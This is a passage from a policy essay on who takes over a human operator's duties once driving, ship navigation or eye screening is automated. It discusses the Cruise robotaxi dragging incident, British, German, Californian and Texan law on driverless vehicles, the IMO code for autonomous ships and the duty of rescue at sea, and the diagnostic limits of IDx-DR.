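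The software had wrongly registered a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to move out of traffic after such a collision, which is usually sensible. Engineers call the result a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that this means only a stable stop that makes a further crash less likely, and that the risk need not be minimal. The woman under the car would have been much safer where it first stopped than at the kerb. A side camera had her legs in view throughout. The technical investigators accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

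Remote workers in Arizona received a three-second video of the collision almost immediately, and within five seconds they were connected to the car's cameras and microphones. They saw the woman land on the bonnet and heard the bumps, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman's shorter account, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), suggests that a car that has hit a pedestrian should wait for a remote worker to confirm that it can move. Cars waiting for confirmation jammed San Francisco's junctions during the power cut, but few cars hit pedestrians, so remote workers should seldom face a queue of such requests.

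The contract remote workers seem to have known about the dragging at once, but Cruise's own crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. Later that day, Cruise met officials from the city, from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, and from the federal regulator, NHTSA. By then more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that led the outside investigation. Cruise's staff tried to show the full video over a poor internet connection, and none of them mentioned the dragging aloud.

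The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Over the following year or so, Cruise paid $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors in which it admitted filing a false report. All three payments were penalties for what Cruise had told the authorities or kept from them, not for dragging the woman, to whom it reportedly paid a settlement of at least $8 million. Cruise also dismissed many of its leaders and cut its workforce by 24 per cent, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

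California's Vehicle Code requires a driver in an injury crash to stop, identify himself and give reasonable help, including arranging to get the injured person to hospital. The Cruise car stopped twice, but stopping is the only one of these duties that a car can perform by itself. Somebody still had to find out where the woman was, keep the car still, call an ambulance, stay with her, warn other traffic and give the police a truthful account. The Nissan's driver could have done most of this but fled, so having a person at the scene doesn't guarantee help.

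### The dynamic driving task

Most laws on driverless cars borrow from J3016, a standard published by the engineering society SAE International and best known for its levels of driving automation, from zero to five. It defines the "dynamic driving task" as the moment-to-moment functions needed to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with its lights, horn and signals. The definition explicitly excludes planning the trip and choosing the destination.

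The definition of the dynamic driving task also leaves out a driver's duties other than driving. Somebody must keep the vehicle roadworthy and insured, secure the load, and make sure that children are wearing seatbelts. After a crash, somebody must help the injured and report what happened. The omission is reasonable, since the definition serves to let engineers agree on what a system does. But a robotaxi can perform the whole dynamic driving task, as the standard's higher levels require, without taking over all of a taxi driver's duties. Legislators therefore have to decide who takes on the rest.

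### Britain: the user-in-charge, the authorised entity and the licensed operator

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* begins by requiring that a self-driving vehicle be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in order to intervene. Uber's car in Tempe would have failed this test because it needed an operator to watch the road, and under British law she would have been its driver.

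Every vehicle that passes must have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably the manufacturer or the software developer, that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the government can fine the company, order it to put things right or compensate people, or suspend the vehicle's authorisation.

Some cars will drive themselves for only part of a journey, for example on motorways. While the system is on, the person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) list the duties this person still has: insurance, roadworthiness, a secure load, children's seatbelts, parking, tolls and charges. These are almost exactly the duties that the dynamic driving task leaves out.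 The user-in-charge doesn't have to watch the road but must stay awake, in the driving seat and fit to drive, and may not use a handheld phone.

The car can issue a "transition demand" for the user-in-charge to take over. The Act requires the government to make rules ensuring that the user can perceive the demand and has enough time to prepare and take control while the car keeps driving safely. It does not specify this period in seconds, which is sensible because takeover times vary widely. The user's immunity ends when the period does, but the car must still deal safely with a user who has not responded, so its designer cannot rely on the user to prevent a crash.

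The UK Parliament also excluded from the immunity anyone who leaves the car parked illegally, or who tampers with the equipment so that the system works where it shouldn't. Anyone who climbs into the back while the car is driving still counts as its driver and commits an offence. A person who claims the immunity in court must prove that he was the user-in-charge at the time. He will presumably need the car's data, which the company will normally hold. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), written for insurers, treats access to this data as one of the most important open questions.

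A vehicle that can make a whole journey without a user-in-charge, such as a robotaxi, needs a licensed operator as well as an authorised entity. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. The Department for Transport compares it to a bus operator, which must know where its vehicles are and keep them insured and maintained. *Liability to Licensing*, a guide by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, also lists managing breakdowns and incidents among the operator's duties. Running such a vehicle with neither a licensed operator nor a person in a position to control it is a crime, and a more serious one if somebody dies or is seriously injured.

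"General responsibility" would cover a woman trapped under a car, but it leaves open how quickly the operator must respond and whether it must send anyone. The government can settle both points in regulations, which it has not yet made. British law has never required drivers to give much help either. They must stop and give their details after an injury crash, and report it to the police if they have not done so at the scene, but no general rule requires them to give first aid.

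Parliament was much stricter with companies that conceal information. Individuals responsible for giving the government false information relevant to safety, or for withholding information it has required, face up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. Cruise concealed information after the injury, so the longer sentence would have been available only if another car had later dragged someone in the same way.

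Little of this applies on the road yet. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and the consultation on ten draft principles closed on 9 September 2026. CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects the full system in the second half of 2027. The draft principles in the UK government's *Automated Vehicles* consultation do not cover the handover to a user-in-charge, which ministers plan to deal with separately. In late September insurers were still waiting for the consultation on the wider rules.

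One part of the Act, a permit for driverless passenger services, has been available since May 2026. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reported that the city's first service, which uses Wayve's software in Uber's cars, had not applied for one. It runs under an ordinary private-hire licence, so the law requires a human driver, who keeps all of a minicab driver's usual duties.

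### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in July 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas, and added detailed rules the following year. Under the law, a person called the "technical supervisor" works remotely and can switch off the driving system or approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes. The supervisor needs a technical qualification, training and a driving licence. One supervisor may look after several vehicles and does not have to watch them continuously.

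The supervisor has four main duties. When the vehicle signals that it cannot continue by itself, he must assess the manoeuvre it proposes and approve it if the data are good enough and nobody would be in danger. He must switch off the driving system as soon as the vehicle signals that this is necessary. He must evaluate the vehicle's reports on its condition and act on them. If the vehicle has put itself into a minimal risk condition, he must immediately contact the people inside and arrange whatever road safety requires.

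The keeper, usually the company that runs the vehicle, has most of the remaining duties. It must maintain the vehicle, insure both the vehicle and the supervisor, ensure that traffic rules unrelated to driving itself are followed, and make sure somebody does the supervisor's work. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle can obey traffic law, detect when it reaches its limits, and then stop in the safest place available. The vehicle must also stop this way if it loses its radio link, so it does not rely on the supervisor to stop it.

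This law is the clearest of the four on what the remote person must do. By Porter and colleagues' tests, it states the responsibility well and requires matching training, though it sets no fixed limit on how many vehicles one supervisor can oversee. It is less clear about people outside the vehicle. The supervisor's duty to make contact covers occupants, and the Cruise car had none. The woman underneath it would have been covered by the more general duty to do what road safety requires.

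German criminal law partly fills this gap. Anyone who fails to help in an accident, when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of them, faces up to a year in prison. The rule applies to bystanders and therefore to a robotaxi's passengers. A passenger may be the only person there to help someone the car has hit. Passengers with a German driving licence may know what to do, because they had to learn first aid to get it.

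### California and Texas

California's regulators hold the manufacturer responsible for driverless cars, but until this year the police had no way to ticket one for a traffic violation. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The notice carries no fine of its own, although some news reports call it a citation, but it does put the violation on record with the DMV, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

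The notices came into use alongside regulations that the California DMV announced on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless testing in 2018. Companies must answer calls from emergency responders within 30 seconds, as ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reported, and officials can electronically close an area to driverless cars during an emergency. Companies must also support responders' training and tell them how to move a vehicle off the road. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle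 regulations*.

These rules respond to blocked emergency scenes like those in San Francisco. A dispatcher left on hold would now have evidence of a breach after 30 seconds. But a company can answer within that time and still take half an hour to move the car, so police officers and firefighters may still have to move it themselves. Closing an area electronically keeps more cars from arriving but doesn't help with one that is already stuck.

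A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the driving system as the operator for the purpose of traffic violations. After a crash, however, it requires "the automated motor vehicle or any human operator" to comply with the usual duties, which include giving names and insurance details and providing reasonable help to the injured. If nobody is on board, this wording leaves the car with a duty to help. If Porter and colleagues are right that machines cannot have duties, the legislature assigned this one to nobody. A court would probably look for a company responsible for the car, but an injured person shouldn't have to wait for that to get help.

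The state has since tightened its control over the companies. A 2025 statute requires them to get the state's authorisation for commercial vehicles that run without a driver, and lets the state suspend or restrict that authorisation. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June that the new regulations would require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight, after robotaxis had blocked responders there too. An emergency response plan is useful because the company has to decide in advance who will answer the phone and who will go to the car.

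| | Britain | Germany | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving lawfully | Authorised self-driving entity | Manufacturer builds the vehicle to comply; keeper runs it | Manufacturer | Owner of the driving system |
| Trouble during a journey | Licensed operator, or the user-in-charge after a transition demand | Technical supervisor | Manufacturer's remote staff | The authorised company |
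| Upkeep and insurance | Licensed operator or user-in-charge | Keeper | Manufacturer | The authorised company |
| Helping an injured person outside the car | Nobody named | Anyone at the scene | The driver; unclear if there is none | The vehicle or any human operator |
| If nobody performs the duty | Penalties or suspension once the system is in force | Vehicle stops itself; authorities can withdraw approval | DMV can restrict or suspend the permit | State can restrict or suspend authorisation |
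| Position in October 2026 | Passenger permits available; authorisation not yet possible | In force | Emergency rules in force since July | Tighter rules introduced this year |

### Operating limits without an attentive driver

Drivers also decide when and where not to drive. A driver may wait for thick fog to clear or take another street to avoid smoke. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the car industry's safety standards have implicitly depended on this judgment. An engineer can show that a system is safe within its operating limits and rely on a human operator to keep it within them. Without an attentive driver, the vehicle has to enforce those limits itself.

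A system that has gone beyond its limits may lack the information it needs to detect this. Koopman and Widen give the example of software whose training data included too few people in yellow clothes. It might fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as somebody directing traffic, or even as a person. The software would then have no reason to stop or ask for help, so a remote worker who responds only to requests would not learn of the problem.

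Koopman and Widen also object to treating safety as simply minimizing total harm. If driverless cars halved road deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths, many people would reasonably reject the result despite the lower total. Koopman and Widen would define an acceptably safe system as one that meets a set of constraints, only one of which is low overall risk. For example, a car might have to leave the traffic lane whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, even if the car's software calculates no danger of a collision. Another rule might keep cars out of a street where a robotaxi is already stuck.

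Both rules would have been useful in San Francisco on 20 December. More than a year earlier, Koopman and Widen had asked what would happen to robotaxis if a disaster cut off communications or the power to traffic signals. A weakness of their definition is that the constraints come from "stakeholders", who will propose conflicting ones if they want different things from a car. A fire chief would want a car that can't handle its situation to move out of the way immediately, whereas the Cruise crash suggests that it should sometimes stay where it is. Someone has to choose between these constraints, and it is better for a regulator to do so openly beforehand than for a programmer to do so without realising there was a choice.

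The four laws already follow this argument on operating limits. None of them requires a passenger in the back of a robotaxi to judge whether fog is too thick for the vehicle to drive itself. A British authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances a vehicle may drive itself. If the vehicle goes outside those limits, the user-in-charge is not to blame unless they have interfered with the equipment or know that someone else has. German law requires vehicles to detect their own limits.

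### Companies and people at the scene

Lawmakers have good reasons to place most of a driver's duties on a company. After a crash, a company can correct the software in every car it runs, while a human driver who learns from the crash improves only their own driving. A company can also pay for serious injuries, and a regulator can take its whole fleet off the road. It chooses the software, the remote staff and the number of people on each shift, much as Rath chose the mechanic for the brakes she had a non-delegable duty to maintain. If the law makes the company responsible, prosecutors and the public have less reason to blame a remote worker who had a few seconds to act and a poor camera view.

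The objection to giving a company the duty to help after a crash is that it has nobody at the scene. Its staff can call an ambulance, speak through the car's loudspeaker and stop the car from moving. Stopping the car would have prevented it from dragging the pedestrian in the Cruise crash. But staff can't press on a wound, pull someone away from a fire or put out a warning triangle round the bend. On a busy street somebody else will probably do these things, but on an empty road at night there may be nobody. Bystanders may also assume that the company is already helping.

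How much this matters depends partly on what human drivers do after a crash. Many are hurt or in shock, few have practised first aid recently, and some flee, as the Nissan's driver did. If driverless cars also have far fewer serious crashes, as Waymo's figures suggest, a city may be better off with them even if fewer people are there to help. But fewer crashes overall do not help someone lying injured in the road, and a company can both reduce crashes and respond well to those that still happen.

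Legislators could make the companies' duties more specific without putting drivers back in the cars. They could bar a car that has hit a person from moving until a human has checked around and under it, unless leaving it there is plainly more dangerous. They could also set a maximum time for a trained employee to reach the scene, which would be expensive in the countryside but fairly cheap in a dense city where the company already has roadside staff. The 30-second limit for answering responders' calls comes closest to such a specific duty among the rules California adopted this year, because a dispatcher can time whether the company has met it.

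## Uncrewed ships and the duty to rescue people at sea

A ship's master, the person in command, must help people in distress at sea even if the ship had nothing to do with their trouble, whereas traffic laws mostly require drivers to help after their own crashes. Far from land, a passing cargo ship may be the only help within reach. Several countries are now testing cargo ships that can sail without a crew, and these can come across a life raft as easily as crewed ships can.

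### The duty to help people in distress

The duty to rescue people at sea is old, but governments did not write it into treaties until 1910. One of that year's conventions required ships' masters to help anybody in danger of being lost at sea, "even though an enemy" (Halog, *(No) Help in Sight*). Papanicolopulu (2022) argues in *The Historical Origins of the Duty to Save Life at Sea* that the principle has always been part of international law, but its content has changed with navigation technology.

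The main texts today are in two later treaties, both quoted in *Legal Framework* (2025), which was written for the Cranston Inquiry, a British inquiry into the deaths of migrants in the Channel. Article 98 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) obliges states to require the masters of ships flying their flags to assist anyone they find at sea in danger of being lost. A master who learns of people in distress elsewhere must also go to their rescue as fast as possible, as far as this can reasonably be expected of him. He need not do either if it would put his ship, crew or passengers in serious danger. According to Halog, a ship several days away need not go if others are much closer, but it might have to if it were the only one available.

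The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) binds masters directly. Under regulation 33 of its Chapter V, a master who receives a distress signal from any source and can help must go with all speed. A master who cannot go, or who thinks it unreasonable or unnecessary in the special circumstances, must record the reason in the ship's log. Purely commercial reasons would probably not be enough, according to Lloyd's List. SOLAS sets no penalty for breaking this rule, but national law can. In Britain, a master who breaks it can go to prison for up to two years.

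Both treaties also require coastal states to run rescue services. Staff at their coordination centres are on duty round the clock and can send lifeboats and helicopters or ask nearby ships to help.

When governments wrote these rules, every ship had a master on board and a crew who could lower a boat or throw a rope. So the exception for serious danger mentions the crew, and lawyers judge what is reasonable by asking what an ordinary seaman would have done. But neither passage expressly requires the master to be on the ship, so the master could arguably be ashore.

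### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, acknowledges in the preamble to its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* that its earlier rules assumed a minimum crew on board. Its safety committee adopted the code in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July, but it is voluntary for governments and covers only cargo ships. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives target dates of 1 July 2030 for adopting a binding version and 1 January 2032 for its entry into force. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*.

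Every autonomous ship should have a human master, who may work from a remote operations centre ashore. The master is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times and should have the means to intervene. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be in charge at any moment. If anybody is on board, the master should be too.

Remote operators should be at least as well qualified as the seafarers they replace, and should have ample time and information to understand a situation before they take charge of it. Companies should not give them tasks they cannot carry out safely and effectively from the centre. This rule resembles Porter and colleagues' test that a responsibility must be achievable. It is a good rule, but it does not specify who should do those tasks instead when nobody is on board.

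Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, points out a tension in how the code treats autonomous equipment. The code defines it as equipment that can decide what to do without human intervention, yet requires people to supervise it and be ready to take over. That requirement helps with rescue because it means somebody has the authority to turn the ship round.

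The code's chapter on search and rescue leaves the existing duty with the master. Each ship should have its own plan for helping people in distress, and rescue equipment that works safely without a crew. It should also have somewhere safe for survivors to stay until they reach land, with a way of talking to the remote centre. IMO decided in June 2025 that uncrewed ships should be able to assist people in distress, as Marine Link reported in *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025).

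The chapter doesn't specify how many survivors a ship should be able to shelter, or for how long. The state that approves the ship may also agree to waive the chapter, depending on how the ship will operate. The master's duties under SOLAS would still apply after a waiver, but the ship could have no means of rescuing anyone.

### A lookout "by sight and hearing"

A ship can help people in trouble only if someone or something notices them. Rule 5 of the 1972 international collision regulations requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". The lookout must be good enough to fully assess the situation and the risk of collision.

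On a strict reading, sight and hearing are human senses, and radar and other equipment can only add to them. A ship with only software on watch would then break the rule, however good its sensors. On a looser reading, the appraisal is what matters, and cameras and microphones are acceptable if they support it. Thermal cameras work in the dark, and software doesn't lose concentration after half an hour as Mackworth's volunteers did.

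The looser reading seems right when a qualified person is watching and listening to a live feed. It is harder to accept for software alone, which may fail to recognise objects its developers did not prepare it for, as Uber's did in Tempe. The code requires autonomous ships to comply with the collision regulations and allows remote operators to keep watch from shore, but it doesn't explain what "sight and hearing" means on a ship with nobody on board.

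The rule also concerns collisions, and a life raft is no danger to a large cargo ship. A sailor looking out for other vessels would also notice and understand a flare or a waving arm. Under the code, a navigation system should monitor everything necessary for safe navigation, but the rescue chapter does not require equipment that can detect people in distress. A designer could therefore build a system that steers round the raft without reporting it. This is the most worrying gap in the code, because everything else in the rescue chapter depends on somebody knowing the raft is there.

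### An uncrewed cargo ship meets a life raft

Suppose a cargo ship with nobody on board is crossing the North Atlantic at 12 knots, beyond the range of rescue helicopters. One of its cameras picks up a life raft two nautical miles ahead. Four people are in it, one of them injured and barely conscious. Unless the ship slows down, it will pass them in ten minutes.

| Step | What a device can do | What a remote operator can do | What only people on the scene can do |
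|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pick up the raft by camera or radar, or its beacon by radio | Recognise that the people in it need help | Nothing essential |
| Relaying the alert | Send the raft's position ashore at once | Call the rescue centre and answer its questions | Nothing essential |
| Approaching | Steer towards the raft and slow down | Choose the side, speed and distance | Nothing essential in calm weather |
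| Standing by | Hold position and light up the raft | Talk to the survivors and watch for changes | Throw a line if the raft drifts away |
| Taking people aboard | Lower a ladder or platform | Explain how to use it | Lift someone who cannot climb; treat injuries |

A raft is hard to detect because it sits low in the water and reflects radar poorly. But if it has a working beacon, a radio receiver can pick up the signal at night or in fog, when a sailor might see nothing. Equipment can then report the position faster and more accurately than a person could. The remote operator still has to check the pictures for people, because an empty raft and an occupied one need different responses.

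Approaching the raft takes more skill. A loaded ship can take a mile or more to stop, and it can crush the survivors if it drifts onto the raft. A master normally positions the ship upwind so that the hull shelters the raft from the waves. A remote operator could probably do this with good cameras, since a short signal delay matters little at low speeds. However, cameras that point at the horizon may not show the raft when it is beside the hull.

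An uncrewed ship might be good at standing by. It can shelter a raft and keep track of its position, even if nobody comes aboard. The remote master has to stay with the emergency for as long as it lasts, perhaps a day or more. If he also commanded other ships, someone else would have to take them over. The code's manning rules are unclear on whether one person may command several ships at once.

Taking people aboard is the hardest step without a crew. Three of the four survivors might climb a ladder if the sea is calm and they are not too cold, but the injured one cannot. The other three would have to get him into a sling or on to a platform themselves, following instructions from a loudspeaker. Some of the crew's work would pass to the survivors, much as some of the crossing keeper's work passed to drivers. Unlike the drivers, though, the survivors are exhausted and may never have seen the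 equipment.

Once on board, survivors could find food, water and basic medical supplies. Halog thinks all this is technically feasible, and that the ship could then carry them to port. He accepts that nobody could give them trained medical care. A doctor could advise by radio, but one of the survivors would have to carry out the treatment, such as putting on a splint.

Taking four survivors aboard an uncrewed ship would also seem to breach the code, which says that the master should be physically on board if anyone else is. The drafters presumably did not intend this, since they also wanted survivors to be able to talk to the remote centre. A binding version should make an explicit exception for people the ship has rescued.

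### How much to expect of an uncrewed ship

Some lawyers think the duty is limited to what the ship can do. UNCLOS refers to what is reasonable, and SOLAS applies to a master who is in a position to help. They argue that it isn't reasonable to expect a rescue from a ship with nobody on board to pull people out of the water or look after them, so relaying the alert might be enough. The argument has some merit, because under IMO's guidelines a master's treatment of survivors is already judged by the capabilities and limitations of the ship. A ship that reports a raft and stays beside it also helps the people inside a great deal.

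But Article 98 supports this view less well than it first appears to. The word "reasonably" qualifies the duty to go to people the master has heard are in distress. The duty to assist people he has found, like those in the raft, has only the exception for serious danger. Without a crew, much of that exception disappears, because only the ship is left to protect. An uncrewed ship might have to approach in a storm that would excuse a crewed one. Tomas Heidar, a judge at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, describes the duty as applying to all vessels.

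Halog raises a more basic objection, that a duty to rescue implies a duty to prepare. If a ship's limits defined its master's duty, an owner could avoid the cost of rescue by ordering a ship with no ladder or shelter. Halog argues that a state which lets such a ship fly its flag has not taken the care that UNCLOS requires. He concludes that passing on a distress signal isn't enough and that owners must build in rescue equipment. He bases this on a draft of IMO's code, whose rescue provisions were much like the final ones.

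Owners could object that a heated cabin for survivors, with water and a toilet, would use up part of what they save by having no crew. Halog answers that purely commercial considerations cannot outweigh the duty to save lives. That doesn't fully settle the objection, because the money for a cabin that survivors might use once in the ship's life could save more people if it paid for rescue helicopters. However, an owner who leaves out the cabin is unlikely to spend the savings on helicopters.

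If uncrewed ships became common, people in rafts could wait much longer for rescue. Suppose ships pass within sight of a raft at random times, on average once every six hours. The survivors can expect to wait six hours for a ship. If half the ships could not take anyone aboard, the expected wait for a ship that could rescue them would be 12 hours, which could easily be fatal in cold water or bad weather.

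A better argument for uncrewed ships is that no crew can drown when one sinks. If they prevented enough deaths among seafarers, total deaths at sea could fall even if people in rafts waited longer for rescue. There are too few uncrewed ships to measure either effect. The extra risk would also fall on different people, such as fishermen, yacht crews and migrants, and Koopman and Widen's objection to judging driverless cars by total harm applies here too. Owners don't have to choose between removing the crew and helping survivors, because an uncrewed ship can still have a ladder and a cabin for them.

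Another view is that the duty is unchanged but passes to the remote master or the company. The code assigns it to the master, who is the right person to decide whether the ship should turn round but should not have to answer for equipment that the company never fitted. If the ship had no ladder, he could truthfully log that he was unable to take anyone aboard, and perhaps nobody would have broken the SOLAS rule. Or a court might blame him anyway, making him what Ryan and colleagues call a liability sink.

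It would be fairer to hold the master responsible for his decisions and the company for the equipment. Traynor reasoned similarly about Rath's duty to maintain her brakes. IMO's committee has not tried to divide the master's duties this way. In May it agreed that the code did not need separate provisions on delegating them "at this stage".

### Trials so far

The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) names the *Zhi Fei*, a Chinese ship, as the first to complete a container voyage autonomously from end to end. Japan has told IMO about trials with four vessels and two remote centres, part of MEGURI 2040, a project to prepare for commercial use. IMO says few ships are crewless or remotely operated so far, but the number in trials is growing.

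Many autonomous ships may keep some crew. Kei (2026) writes in *MASS Momentum* that attention is shifting from fully unmanned ships to ones that people supervise or support remotely. He is a vice-president of ABS, an American organisation that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them. Even a small crew could throw a rope and bandage a wound, though two or three people might struggle to lift survivors out of the water.

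Short coastal routes are a sensible place to start, because lifeboats and helicopters are usually close. For the same reason, trials there will provide little evidence about rescuing people from a raft in the middle of an ocean. IMO's committee plans to work out in December 2026 how governments should collect experience with the code before it becomes binding. Governments could ask companies to rehearse a rescue in open water with volunteers in a raft, including one acting as a casualty who cannot climb.

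## Automated screening for diabetic eye disease

An eye specialist checking for one disease will often notice another. IDx-DR, a program now sold as LumineticsCore, checks only for diabetic retinopathy. In this disease, high blood sugar damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, often long before the patient's sight gets worse. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR to give a result without a clinician reading the photographs of the retina. It was the first diagnostic program in any field of medicine to receive such an authorisation.

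Treatment works best early, so doctors advise most people with diabetes to have a yearly eye exam. More than half miss it, even in rich countries, according to *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. IDx-DR lets patients have the test at their regular doctor's clinic.

### From photograph to result

An operator on the clinic's staff photographs each eye twice, once centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and once on the fovea, which gives the sharpest vision. The clinic's computer sends the four pictures to the company's server. Within seconds, one algorithm checks whether they show the right area and are sharp and well lit. If the pictures fail, the operator tries again. In the trial that led to the authorisation, the operator widened the patient's pupils with eye drops after three failed attempts and could then make three more. If those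 also failed, the patient got no result.

If the pictures pass, separate detectors look for signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines their outputs into a single result for each patient. There are two possible results, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018). If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, the result is an instruction to the clinic to refer the patient. Otherwise, it is "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months".

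*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the program at ten primary care practices on 900 adults with diabetes and no known history of retinopathy. The operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs and depth scans of the same patients, which readers in Wisconsin graded without knowing the program's results.

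IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 participants with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detects) was 87.2 per cent and its specificity (the share of other patients it clears) was 90.7 per cent. It gave a result for 96.1 per cent of the participants whom the readers could grade.

Michael Abràmoff founded the company, which paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end. The figures compare well with those for specialists, who also miss cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked into the eye directly detected only 33, 34 or 73 per cent of cases. Those studies examined different patients, so the comparison is rough.

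### One question about one disease

The trial measured only how well IDx-DR determines whether a person with diabetes has more than mild retinopathy, including swelling at the centre of the retina. A full eye examination also looks for glaucoma, cataract and other conditions. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* warns patients not to rely on the device to detect any other disease.

The Wisconsin readers saw a possible sign of glaucoma in 11 participants, and IDx-DR gave six of them a negative result. It also gave a negative result to 13 of the 26 with possible signs of macular degeneration, another disease of the retina. The trial was not designed to measure this, and many of these people may have had nothing seriously wrong. But someone has to tell patients that a negative result doesn't mean their eyes are healthy.

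In its full reasoning, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA accepted the risk of missed retinopathy partly because the disease progresses slowly and patients should repeat the test. The agency added that patients should still see an eye care professional as usual, and that some of the missed cases would be found then. This is weak reassurance, because the device is most useful to the many patients who skip that examination.

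The clinic also has to choose suitable patients, because the software analyses only photographs, not a patient's age, medical history or symptoms. The FDA's authorisation covers adults who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and the trial excluded people with persistent blurring, loss of vision or floaters. People with these symptoms need an eye specialist, so a nurse or receptionist has to ask about symptoms first. German law requires driverless vehicles to detect their own operating limits, but IDx-DR checks only one of its own, the quality of the photographs.

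### A thousand patients

Suppose 1,000 suitable adults take the test and 200 of them have more than mild retinopathy. This is close to the rate among trial participants whom the researchers had not recruited for high blood sugar, 97 out of 500. The numbers below are based on the trial's figures and on the assumption that about 30 per cent of patients without a result have the disease, as 10 of 33 did in the trial.

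| Result | Patients | Have the disease | Do not | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 236 | 164 | 72 | The clinic refers them and an eye specialist examines them |
| Negative | 725 | 24 | 701 | The clinic explains the result and recalls them in a year |
| No result | 39 | 12 | 27 | The clinic retests them or refers them immediately |

The 72 people the device wrongly refers lose some time and may worry, but a specialist will find the error, and they were due an eye examination anyway. The share of positive results that are wrong depends on how common the disease is. If only 100 of the 1,000 people had it, about half would be wrong.

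The 24 missed patients are harder to help because nobody can tell them from the 701 with correct negative results. Repeating the test would probably miss them again, at least until their disease becomes more obvious. In a smaller study that the FDA reviewed, operators repeated the test ten times on each of 24 people, and 23 of them got the same answer every time. A test a year later should find most of the missed patients, since in the trial IDx-DR detected everyone whose retinopathy was beyond the lowest grade that counts as more than mild. But it missed three of the 19 people whose depth scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina. The clinic therefore has to make sure that patients return each year and know to report any change in their sight before then.

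### Patients without a result

In practice, many more than 39 patients could go without a result. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the program on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital, and only 63.4 per cent got a result. Staff could not get pictures from 10.5 per cent, and the software rejected the pictures of another 26.1 per cent. At that rate, 366 of the 1,000 patients would have no result.

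The study tested the device under worse conditions than it should face in normal use. Staff gave no eye drops and could not retake rejected pictures. The patients were in hospital, and some had already had laser treatment on their eyes. The data date from 2020 and 2021. A clinic that follows the trial's procedure should get much better results, but a busy clinic may also skip the drops.

Patients without a result were often those who most needed an examination. Staff failed to get pictures from 37 per cent of patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, more than three times the overall rate. Age, cataracts and narrow pupils also made failure more likely. A clinic that assumes patients without a result are probably fine will therefore neglect some of its sickest patients. The FDA warns that the clinic must retest these patients or refer them immediately.

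Automation created the duty of taking the photographs, and the skill fades without practice. In the German study, the software rejected 46.9 per cent of a medical student's pictures on the first day and none on the fourth. After a break of 196 days, it rejected 18.8 per cent. This is only one student, but Bainbridge described the same pattern in plant operators. A small practice that tests two or three patients a month may never build the skill.

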